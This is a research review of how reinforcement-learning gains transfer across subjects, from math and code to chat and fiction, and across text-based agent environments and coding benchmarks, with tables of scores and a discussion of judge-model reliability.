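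In one experiment, training only on harder math problems instead of the full range raised AIME scores from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered scores on HumanEval, a coding test, from 82.3 to 73.1. A developer who selects problems only to raise scores on hard math tests may therefore reduce the benefit to easier work in other subjects.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against the shared-pattern account. It compares gradients, the directions in which training on each subject pushes the model's weights. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two subjects, a small training step of size η on the first changes the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) on the second by about −η(g₁·g₂). Training on one subject should therefore help the other when their gradients point the same way. Math and code were the least aligned pair, although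 they should be the most aligned if the shared-pattern account is right.

Tables were the most useful training subject, raising simulation scores by 14.6 points. Training on math raised them by 5.0 points, and math was among the least transferable of the six subjects. Yang and colleagues think models have already trained on so much math and code that more practice mainly improves specialised skills. Their main models have only 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and each single-subject run used 1,000 problems, so the ranking may not hold for larger models. The ranking still suggests that developers chose math and code because they are easy to score rather than because they prepare models especially well for other subjects.

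### Why the verdict is harsher than for math alone

Huan and colleagues were more optimistic about transfer from reinforcement learning, partly because they started from base models, which had more to gain. Most models in *Breaking Barriers* already followed instructions or reasoned at length before the training under study.

The studies also score results differently, since Huan and colleagues averaged relative gains. When Hu and colleagues recalculated their own results that way, the out-of-domain average changed from a loss of 3.19 points to a gain of 90.61%. A few models with very low starting scores caused that gain, and 11 of the 18 models still got worse. The typical model lost a little under either method, so the averages mostly reflect how each method weights the models.

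The small size of most of the models limits both results. Of the 18 models, 14 have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the model in the main controlled runs has 1.5 billion. That model scored 26.1% on MedQA before training, not far above guessing, so it had little medical knowledge for better reasoning to draw on. DeepCoder-14B started at 78.1% and scored 79.1% after training on code. Its legal score also held steady, but its finance score fell from 72.0 to 50.0. The researchers found no sign that larger models transfer better, but they compared only a few model families, and in one of those the starting model changed along with the size.

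Every question in the study also has an answer key. During training on knowledge problems, the program rewarded the model only if its answer matched the expected text. The results therefore cover a change of subject but not a change in the kind of reward. A model could pick the right answer to a legal question and still write a poor memo about it, or improve its memos without scoring higher on the questions.

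### Training on several subjects at once

If skills transfer only weakly between subjects, the obvious remedy is to train on more subjects. A general agent has to hold all of these skills in one set of weights, so it matters whether training on one subject makes the agent worse at another.

Cheng and colleagues combined their six sets of 3,000 problems and found that the mixed model matched or beat the single-subject models on each subject's benchmarks. The mixed model trained on as many problems in each subject as the single-subject models did, and six times as many overall, so the result shows that adding subjects did no obvious harm. Hu and colleagues instead divided a fixed total of 40,000 problems among three areas. Their mixed model gained 1.91 points in code but lost 3.62 in math and 2.17 in the knowledge subjects. Most of the math loss came from MATH-500, where their repeat runs had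 also scored oddly low.

Training on a broader mixture of subjects doesn't necessarily help with tasks outside that mixture. Cheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, trained on six subjects, scored 55.5 on the instruction-following test IFEval, while a rival model trained on math scored 55.3. On logic grid puzzles, which were in the mixture, their model scored 45.2 and the math-trained model scored 1.2.

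*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison across five areas: math, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million example answers, which reduces the risk that later gains only reflect better formatting. They then trained a separate copy in each area with 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Because each target area had a copy trained directly on it, the scores make it possible to calculate the transfer share.

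| Target benchmark | Before | Direct training | After math | After coding | Share from math | Share from coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 56.0 | 77.7 | – | 61.6 | – | 0.26 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 59.6 | – | 0.40 | – |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 1.42 | 0.35 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
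| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On the benchmarks in the table, math and coding practice each produced at least a quarter of the direct gain in the other subject and in science. Math training improved science scores more than science training did, possibly because the science questions depend heavily on calculation. On following instructions and using tools, math and coding practice produced less than a tenth of the direct gain. The last three benchmarks had only one run each, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is large. Even among checkable tasks, then, math and coding practice helps much less with work that doesn't resemble a reasoning problem.

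Combining the subjects still worked well. A single model trained on all five for 1,000 steps scored 81.2 on AIME, 61.2 on IFBench and 60.7 on tool use, beating the specialist model in each case. Merging the tool-use and coding specialists raised the tool-use score from 59.1 to 62.3, even though training on coding alone had barely improved tool use. The researchers suggest that other skills become useful once the model has learned to use tools.

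Average scores can hide losses on individual problems. Based on the printed success rates for the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the mixed model did better than the math specialist on 12, worse on nine and the same on nine. On one problem, the mixed model succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 5% for the specialist, but on another it succeeded in 58%, compared with the specialist's 81%.

Other researchers report more serious conflicts. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) notes that joint training often produces uneven gains and can become unstable, and that training on one subject can harm performance on another even when their gradients point in similar directions. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes a run in which math scores fell although the gradients for math and question answering looked unrelated across the whole model. The overall figure hid consistent conflict or agreement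 in individual parts of the network. These results weaken the gradient evidence from Yang and colleagues, since overall alignment evidently misses some of the interaction. *CARE-RL* (2026) proposes protecting earlier skills while training on math, chat and instructions in turn, and reports better results on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Mixing subjects may also weaken a model's ability to judge its own reasoning, which would be valuable in work that no program can check. Benchmark scores don't measure this ability. *To Mix or To Merge* tested it by having each model read its own reasoning, without the final answer, and judge whether it was good enough to support a correct one. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 83.3 on average. Afterward, the tool-use specialist scored 91.1, while the mixed model scored 58.1, and only 27.5 on instruction-following tasks. The test used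 only one wording of the question and counted any verdict the grading program couldn't read as a rejection, so some of the drop may again be due to format.

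## From checkable answers to conversation and writing

The law and medicine questions in the last set of experiments still had answer keys. Conversation and writing have none, so developers have to change the scoring as well as the prompts. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately in controlled runs, so their results can show how much each matters.

Each main run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from one of three pools. The math pool holds competition problems. The web pool holds questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering, with reference answers. The chat pool holds ordinary requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project, and only 4.4% of them concern math or statistics. The reward model scored responses without access to reference answers.

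Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts), measured conversation. In both, a language model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is a win rate. The judge here was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, so the scores include no human ratings of the answers.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME (2024–2026) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
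| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

### The transfer shares

If chat training with a reward model counts as direct training for conversation, the transfer share of math training on AlpacaEval is

(29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3) = 25.6 / 56.9, or about 0.45

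On Arena-Hard, the share is 37.7/52.9, or about 0.71. In the other direction, chat training added 7.6 points on MATH500, compared with 8.2 from math training (a share of 0.93), and 4.0 points on AIME, compared with 6.6 (0.61). Chat training helped with ordinary math problems nearly as much as math training did, but math training missed much of the possible improvement in conversation.

None of these shares is precise. The AIME share is based on 90 problems, and when Yin and colleagues repeated a different run with a new random seed, its AIME score changed by 1.5 points. The gap between math and chat training is only 2.6 points. The AlpacaEval share depends on which reward model is used for chat training. With two smaller reward models, chat training reached 54.0 and 53.5 instead of 61.2, which would put the share just above one half.

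The share also depends on when training stops. After five passes through the prompts, the math run scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval and the chat run 42.4, a share of 0.60. The math run made most of its gain in those five passes. Over the next ten, it gained less than three points, while the chat run gained almost 19.

More checkable data doesn't seem to remove this limit. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 230,000 questions from many fields, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, while a model trained on only 1,000 chat prompts scored 34.8.

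### Why chat helps math more than math helps chat

A verifier doesn't reward clear explanations, but a reward model should. Replacing the verifier with a reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval and 7.8 on Arena-Hard with the web prompts, but only 4.4 and 1.6 points with math prompts.

Improving conversation required both a reward for conversational quality and prompts that call for conversation. With the reward model held fixed, the AlpacaEval score was 34.3 after training on math prompts, 47.8 on web prompts, 54.0 on an equal mix of math and chat, and 61.2 on chat alone. Math prompts likely helped least because good solutions to a competition problem differ little apart from the answer, so even a reward model has little else to compare. A question about business or history leaves more room for a better or worse explanation.

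Math in particular needed neither. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model already reflects correctness to some extent, since people tend to prefer correct answers. The model also seems to have had much of the skill beforehand. The run on 1,000 chat prompts raised its score on HumanEval, the coding test, from 58.5 to 83.5, and none of the longer chat runs scored higher. So few prompts, hardly any of them about math, are unlikely to have taught the model much new.

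The researchers argue that chat training improved the model's reasoning. They sorted its mistakes on MATH500 into formatting errors, where the reasoning was right but the answer came in the wrong form, and reasoning errors. Chat training cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of responses to 20.0%, while formatting errors were rare to begin with, at 1.8%. However, the reasoning errors included endless repetition and answers that only restated the problem, so some of the drop may come from the model learning to finish its answers rather than to reason better.

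### Learning to answer at all

The same suspicion applies more strongly to conversation, because a base model hasn't been taught to answer a request and then stop. On Arena-Hard, the base model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of prompts. After math training with a verifier, it did so on 3.2%. Arena-Hard counts a heavy defeat three times, so rambling on a quarter of the prompts can lower a model's score a lot, and learning to stop can recover much of that loss.

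A copy of the base model trained to imitate 5,000 written math solutions scored 5.2 on AlpacaEval and 25.5 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the base model, so practice with math text isn't enough to cause this improvement. The models trained with reinforcement learning had to produce complete answers of their own to earn any reward, which is a plausible reason why they improved.

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger base model and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Results from the Llama model help show what math training adds when a model can already converse. The shares below are calculated from their scores.

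| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 before | Share from math | Arena-Hard before | Share from math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 0.45 | 26.5 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 0.43 | 45.6 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 0.17 | 26.0 | 0.06 |

On the Llama model, math training with a verifier raised AlpacaEval by 2.5 points and Arena-Hard by 1.2, while chat training raised them by 14.3 and 19.9. Math training helped much less here than in the headline figures, and this case is closer to that of a company that wants to improve an existing assistant.

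The Llama result is also hard to interpret, because math training raised the MATH500 score by only 3.2 points. But training on the same math prompts with a reward model raised AlpacaEval by 9.1 points, so the model could still learn something about conversation from math problems, though it learned little of this when trained with the verifier. Chat training again did about as well as math training on MATH500, scoring 47.2 against 46.8.

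### Length, style and the choice of judge

Judge models may favour long, heavily formatted answers, and training with a reward model did make the answers longer. The median AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens after chat training and about 440 after training with a verifier. AlpacaEval's score already adjusts for length. Arena-Hard's separate correction for length and formatting lowered the chat-trained model's score from 79.4 to 77.0 and the math-trained model's from 64.2 to 62.8. The gap between them narrowed only from 15.2 to 14.2 points, so length and formatting can't explain most of it.

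A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but gave them all much lower scores. On AlpacaEval, the math-trained model scored 8.9 and the chat-trained one 21.9, a gap of 13 points compared with 31 under the first judge, so the size of the result evidently depends a lot on the judge. Gemini didn't score the base model, so the shares can't be recalculated.

Both judges may also favor some qualities that the reward model favors but human readers don't. If so, the true share from math is higher than 0.45. The experiment can't settle this without human raters.

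### Training on both

In practice a developer would rather have both gains than choose, and Yin and colleagues tried several ways of combining them.

| Combination | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half math, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half math with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Math with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
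| Chat with reward model, then math with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

All four combinations kept the math gains and most of the Arena-Hard gains. The two sequential runs had twice as much training as the mixed runs, so their higher scores aren't evidence that training in sequence works better than mixing.

AlpacaEval is the exception. Every combination scored below the 61.2 of chat training alone, and the model trained on chat and then math lost nine points in the second stage. Its Arena-Hard score didn't fall, so there isn't enough evidence yet to say that math practice damages conversation. When the second stage used the web questions instead, the AlpacaEval score stayed at 60.4. The verifier alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, and a wider range of questions may have preserved the earlier gains.

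All of these models gave single replies, without extended reasoning beforehand. Answering a request for travel tips is unverifiable work, but it is a small task. Fiction is a harder test because readers want each story to be both good and different from the last.

### Whether the stories start to sound alike

In math, 16 identical correct answers are a success. In fiction they would be a failure, and one that reinforcement learning could plausibly cause.

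*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines at which stage of training a model's answers lose their variety. The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter size of Olmo 3, an open model family with a version published after every stage. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The 15 tasks included stories, summaries and contested moral and political topics.

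The version built for reasoning lost 62% of the base model's variety when it learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked examples from two other models. Preference training (in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers) removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards restored 4%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety on average, and nearly all of it on stories.

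Those versions' stories were no better than the base model's, though. A judge model preferred them about half the time. It preferred the fully trained reasoning version's stories more than 97% of the time, but those stories were less varied. The 16 it wrote per prompt had gone from the equivalent of about seven distinct stories to fewer than three.

This result doesn't prove that checkable rewards leave writing unchanged. The training hardly improved math either, so the models had learned little that could help or harm their writing. On GSM8K, a test of school math, the base model solved 56% of problems on its first attempt, and the versions trained only with reinforcement learning solved between 50% and 61%.

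Results were similar for a larger model from the same family. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off published short stories partway through, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and had four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them. The researchers then compared the continuations with the original text in theme, emotion and style.

On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. This variation fell to 0.84 times the human level after imitation training and 0.49 times after preference training, and it was 0.52 times after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The rhythm of the stories changed similarly. Human authors dwell on a subject for several sentences and then jump to another. This unevenness was 15% below the human level after imitation training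 and 22% below it after preference training, and it stayed there after reinforcement learning.

By the end of training, conflict had fallen from about 47% of sentences in the base model to 7.5%, compared with roughly 20% in the original stories. Neutral narration had grown from 13% to 45%, and continuations of professional and amateur stories had become hard to tell apart in style. Nobody rated the stories, so Li and colleagues can't say whether readers mind. Reinforcement learning came last, when the model had little variety left, so it couldn't have reduced variety much further.

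The two experiments suggest that imitation and preference training cause most of the sameness. Training a reasoning model with checkable rewards can still contribute to it, because developers often have the model imitate worked reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. In the 7-billion-parameter model, that imitation step was the most damaging.

### Thinking before writing

Many models let users choose whether the model reasons at length before it writes. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed this reasoning in their models, variety didn't return, apart from a slight increase in stories. The sameness was in the trained weights, whether or not the model reasoned first.

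When the models answered without reasoning, the judge's quality rating fell by 4% for stories but by 48% for summaries of news articles. A summary has to be faithful to its source, so it has more in common with a checkable task than a story does. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the models had never practised answering without reasoning, but it suggests that reasoning helps more with exposition than with fiction.

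Research ideas seem to become more uniform when a model's thinking mode is on. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), turning it on in Qwen3-8B raised the share of ideas in one category, which the paper calls "bridge" opportunities, from 49.7% to 71.1%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the ideas spread across categories, fell from 0.658 to 0.481, and the mix moved further from that of human researchers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed in the same direction, but less. For stories, however, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found little meaningful difference in variety between thinking and non-thinking versions of two model families. These comparisons either turn thinking on and off in models that have already had reasoning training or compare two finished versions, so they can't show what the training itself did.

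### What human readers preferred

Blind ratings by people are scarce. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports some for short fiction. The researchers used 20 premises to generate pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from a reasoning model and the other from a non-reasoning model by the same company. Seven students of English and psychology, who weren't told which model wrote which story, chose the story they preferred and compared the two on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement.

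The most informative pair is DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model and they differ mainly in R1's reasoning training. Readers chose R1's story over V3's 42.9% of the time, with a 95% interval from 27.4% to 57.5%. They chose GPT-5's story over GPT-4o's 60.0% of the time at GPT-5's ordinary setting and 62.9% when it reasoned for longer. All three intervals include 50%, and the two OpenAI models differ in many undisclosed ways.

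Readers found R1's stories more emotionally provoking in 61.4% of comparisons but more engaging in only 39.3%. Only the first figure is distinguishable from chance, and with 15 such figures in the study, one or two could stand out by luck.

Reasoning training therefore brought no visible benefit to fiction, but the study could easily have missed one. The researchers estimate that it could reliably detect only a preference at least about 13 points from an even split. Any two readers picked the same story 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. One reader preferred the reasoning models in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. Each reader was fairly consistent about what they valued, so the researchers attribute the disagreement to taste rather than carelessness. If they are right, there may be no single quality of "better writing" that math training could improve, at least among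 stories as close as these.

### What judge models preferred

The same study had a panel of judge models evaluate the 60 pairs, and the panel favoured the reasoning model in 59. Human readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes overall. In the DeepSeek pairs, where human readers leaned towards V3, the judge models chose R1 in 19 of 20.

The researchers had tuned the panel on an older set of stories, where its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.644. Those stories varied more in quality, and a judge that can tell a good story from a bad one may not be able to rank two decent ones. The panel also favored short sentences. GPT-5 writes much shorter sentences than GPT-4o, which may account for part of its advantage, but R1 and V3 write sentences of nearly the same length, and the panel still favored R1.

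Specialised training doesn't fully solve the problem. *LitBench* (2025) describes reward models trained specifically to predict readers' preferences in creative writing, but they still disagreed with human readers about 40% of the time on newly generated stories.

This weakens much of the evidence on conversation and writing, since Karouzos and colleagues' 97% preference for stories written after training and all of Yin and colleagues' conversation scores come from judge models. If those judges share the bias toward reasoning models, the results would overstate transfer. The story panel and the AlpacaEval judge are different models with different instructions, so the bias may not fully carry over, but a gain confirmed only by a judge model deserves less confidence than the same gain confirmed by human readers.

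Training a model to reason about stories can improve its fiction. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), raters who worked in creative writing preferred continuations by a model trained this way. Because the model was trained directly on fiction, the result is not evidence of transfer from coding or math.

### Complaints about commercial models

Users have complained that newer models write worse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked in January 2026 why GPT-5.2 was harder to read than GPT-4.5, and replied, "I think we just screwed that up." *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* (Search Engine Journal) reports his explanation that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering and had limited capacity for the rest. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him conceding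 in November that OpenAI's latest models were very smart but needed more work to be "nice to work with".

Altman was describing how his company divided its attention. Writing would suffer whether it was neglected or harmed by practice at code, so his account doesn't show that such practice does harm. It does count against strong transfer, because if practice at code and math reliably improved writing, a company that concentrated on them would have had less reason to apologise for its models' writing.

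## Whether agent habits carry over to new tools and settings

An agent has to learn which commands its environment accepts, what the environment's responses mean and how to continue after a mistake, whereas a model that writes a story or answers an exam question replies only once. Some of the agent's skills would help in any environment, while others help only where the agent learned them.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five simulated, text-based environments at a time and tested them in the other four. They used GRPO on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, that could already follow instructions. In WebShop the agent searches an online shop and clicks on products, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items as in Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household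 chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid of rooms. A program scores every attempt.

### Harder tasks in the same environment

The researchers classified tasks in each environment as easy or hard by how often the 7-billion-parameter model solved them before training. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, while training on the hard tasks raised it to 81.4. Training on easy tasks therefore produced 60.1 points of the 64.0-point gain from training on hard ones, a transfer share of 0.94. In the other four environments, the share ranges from 0.64 in SearchQA to 0.94 in BabyAI.

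Easy and hard tasks in the same environment use the same commands and get the same kinds of reply, so an agent that has learned how the environment works can use that knowledge on both. It also wastes fewer moves. After practising easy BabyAI tasks, the smaller model averaged 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8. SearchQA may have the lowest share because answering a hard question requires more than knowing how to use the search tool.

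### Unfamiliar environments

Transfer was much weaker when the environment changed. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
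| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41.5 points in the environment where the model trained and by 3.4 points in the others, about a twelfth as much. The smaller model gained 50.7 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others.

The benefit of training in other environments depended heavily on the target environment. It raised the BabyAI score by 10.6 points on average, about half the gain from training on BabyAI directly. It left the SearchQA score unchanged on average and slightly lowered the ALFWorld score. Xi and colleagues attribute this partly to background knowledge, which BabyAI and TextCraft hardly require, and partly to the interface. ALFWorld and SearchQA accept only commands in an exact form and give little feedback. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing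 happens", so an agent that uses the wrong verb doesn't learn the right one.

Neither explanation fits all five environments. The researchers themselves classify TextCraft as just as strict about commands as ALFWorld, and ALFWorld as needing no more outside knowledge than BabyAI. BabyAI is the only environment that lists the valid commands at every step, which removes much of the difficulty of a new interface. That could be why skills learned elsewhere helped so much there, but five environments are too few to separate the possible causes.

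The largest gain in an environment the agent hadn't trained in came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop, where the score rose by 18.5 points. On one shopping task, the agent before training pasted the entire request into the search box, got a list of irrelevant products and chose one from the wrong category. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and found the right item. Writing a short query and reading the results closely are general habits, but this transfer was also easier because both environments have a search command. An agent trained in ALFWorld, which has no such command, repeated nearly identical searches in SearchQA.

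Training could also make an agent worse at a new task. Training on BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of valid commands, which BabyAI provides but WebShop doesn't. Yet the same training raised the smaller model's score from 15.3 to 28.4, so an agent that trains with such a list won't always depend on it.

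The researchers also had GPT-5-mini sort the agents' failures into types. In WebShop, agents that had trained elsewhere contradicted themselves or forgot earlier results in 21.9% of failures, compared with 4.3% for agents that had trained there. In every environment, more than 10% of failures involved an agent confidently giving an answer it hadn't verified. Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to check its work, even in the environment where it trained.

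### Learning a second environment

A developer can also train an agent in one environment and then in another. Xi and colleagues tried all 20 ordered pairs of environments with the larger model. The agents kept most of what they had learned in the first environment, where their scores fell by about two points on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after further training in SearchQA.

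The researchers conclude that these agents match or exceed agents trained only in the second environment, but in 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent trained elsewhere first had a lower final score in the second environment. The average difference across all pairs was 2.3 points. Training in BabyAI first helped with TextCraft (86.0 against 80.9), but training in ALFWorld first led to a much lower BabyAI score (75.6 against 88.8).

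One set of weights can therefore hold the skills for two environments, or for all five, since training on a mixture gave similar results to training in sequence. This is useful to a developer who can build every environment the agent will need. It isn't transfer, though, because the agent still had to train in each environment. Earlier training may have helped it learn the next environment faster, but final scores don't measure learning speed.

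### Which environments do least harm elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well an agent trained there will do in other environments. The researchers, mostly at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). They ran every experiment three times.

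The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so any losses there would have been impossible to measure. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One was trained briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other was trained to imitate example attempts from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. When the imitation-trained model was then trained with reinforcement learning in one environment, its scores in the other environments fell in all 12 comparisons.

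| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average steps per attempt | Gain there | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues argue that two properties of a training environment limit the damage. The first is the amount of information in each observation, measured by its length. An agent that has to pick out what matters from a long description practices a skill it will need elsewhere. The second is the difficulty of planning, measured by the number of steps in an attempt, with each failed attempt counted as 50 steps, the maximum. Long plans give an agent practice at breaking a goal into parts and correcting its course. Sokoban ranks high on both measures, and SciWorld combines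 long plans with observations of medium length. WebShop needs less planning, and ALFWorld has short observations.

The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish this. SciWorld and ALFWorld also score almost the same on the planning measure, at 43.5 and 42.0 steps. The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the more an agent specialises, the more it loses elsewhere. To test that, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long. Its gain in Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's gain in ALFWorld. Its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than the ALFWorld agent's 6.7, so specialisation explains some of the loss but probably not all of it.

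Training in a more realistic environment didn't help agents carry their skills over to a new one. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling everyday objects, but the agent trained in ALFWorld scored 10.0 in SciWorld, while the one trained on Sokoban's abstract grid scored 13.0. Developers who train an agent on copies of office software may make it better at that software without preparing it particularly well for other work.

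The losses here seem to contradict the small gains that Xi and colleagues found, although both groups used WebShop and ALFWorld. The starting models probably account for much of the difference. Liu and colleagues' two models already had some practice in test environments, so they had more skill to lose. The models also come from different families.

Imitation training protected skills in the environments its examples covered but made skills in other environments more likely to decline. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, the model without imitation training held steady on Sokoban (12.5 to 12.8). The imitation-trained model, which had seen no Sokoban examples, fell from 14.1 to 9.0.

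### Adding details that don't matter

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of observation length directly by adding text unrelated to the goal to the observations in half of the training attempts. An agent in ALFWorld might read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor in the room showed a page from an online shop. The goal, commands and reward stayed the same.

The additions raised scores outside the training environment in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.8 points. The WebShop agent gained most consistently. With imitation training beforehand, it scored 25.8 instead of 17.0 on ALFWorld, 11.8 instead of 9.0 on Sokoban, and 15.5 instead of 13.8 on SciWorld. Progress in the training environment hardly changed.

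This is better evidence than the comparison of four environments, because only the observations differed. But it supports only a modest claim. The agent still scored below its starting model in 14 of the 15 comparisons, so the extra text mostly reduced a loss. Adding random details also isn't the same as training in a naturally rich setting, where much of the information matters at some point. The details may help simply by stopping the agent from memorising exactly what each observation looks like.

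### Reasoning before each action

In the main experiments, the agents wrote out their reasoning before every action. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with agents that acted immediately. Skipping the reasoning sometimes made no difference or helped in the training environment. One agent trained in ALFWorld scored 77.0 there without reasoning and 73.0 with it.

Outside the training environment, agents did worse without reasoning in 13 of 17 comparisons. In the most extreme case, a model trained by imitation and then through practice in ALFWorld scored 30.5 in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0 without it. Three of the four exceptions were on Sokoban.

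An agent that acts immediately can learn to associate a familiar observation with the command that usually works, but in a new environment both are unfamiliar. An agent that first writes down its goal and what it has found has a better chance of choosing a sensible action there. However, the researchers turned reasoning on or off for training and testing together, and didn't report how the starting models did without it. Some of the loss may therefore come from testing the agent without reasoning, regardless of what it learned in training.

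### From coding tasks to other coding tasks

Developers train their leading agents on harder, more realistic work than household chores in a text game. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. All three work at Surge AI, which built the tasks and so has an interest in showing that the tasks teach general skills.

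In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent changed a real software project. In the other 700, it used a command line to produce something specific, and a program inspected the result. The agent never saw the tests of the work it had to do. Its reward was

R = (1 if everything that worked before still works, otherwise 0) × (new checks passed / all new checks)

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks scores 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature scores 0. Partial credit lets the agent learn from tasks it can't yet finish, because an attempt that satisfies more of the request still scores higher than one that satisfies less. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all eight of its attempts about 43% of the time, and it would learn nothing from them because they would all get the same score.

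The researchers tested the agent on six benchmarks before and after one pass through the tasks.

| Benchmark | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (issues in real projects) | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder, longer tasks) | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
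| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six scores rose, and together the gains are too large to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks, though three of the individual intervals include zero. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so its 20-point gain means the agent solved five instead of one. For DeepSWE, the table uses a publicly reported starting score. The original model scored 26.5 in the researchers' own run, and using that score would make the gain larger and its interval entirely positive. There was only one training run, so the intervals don't cover differences between runs.

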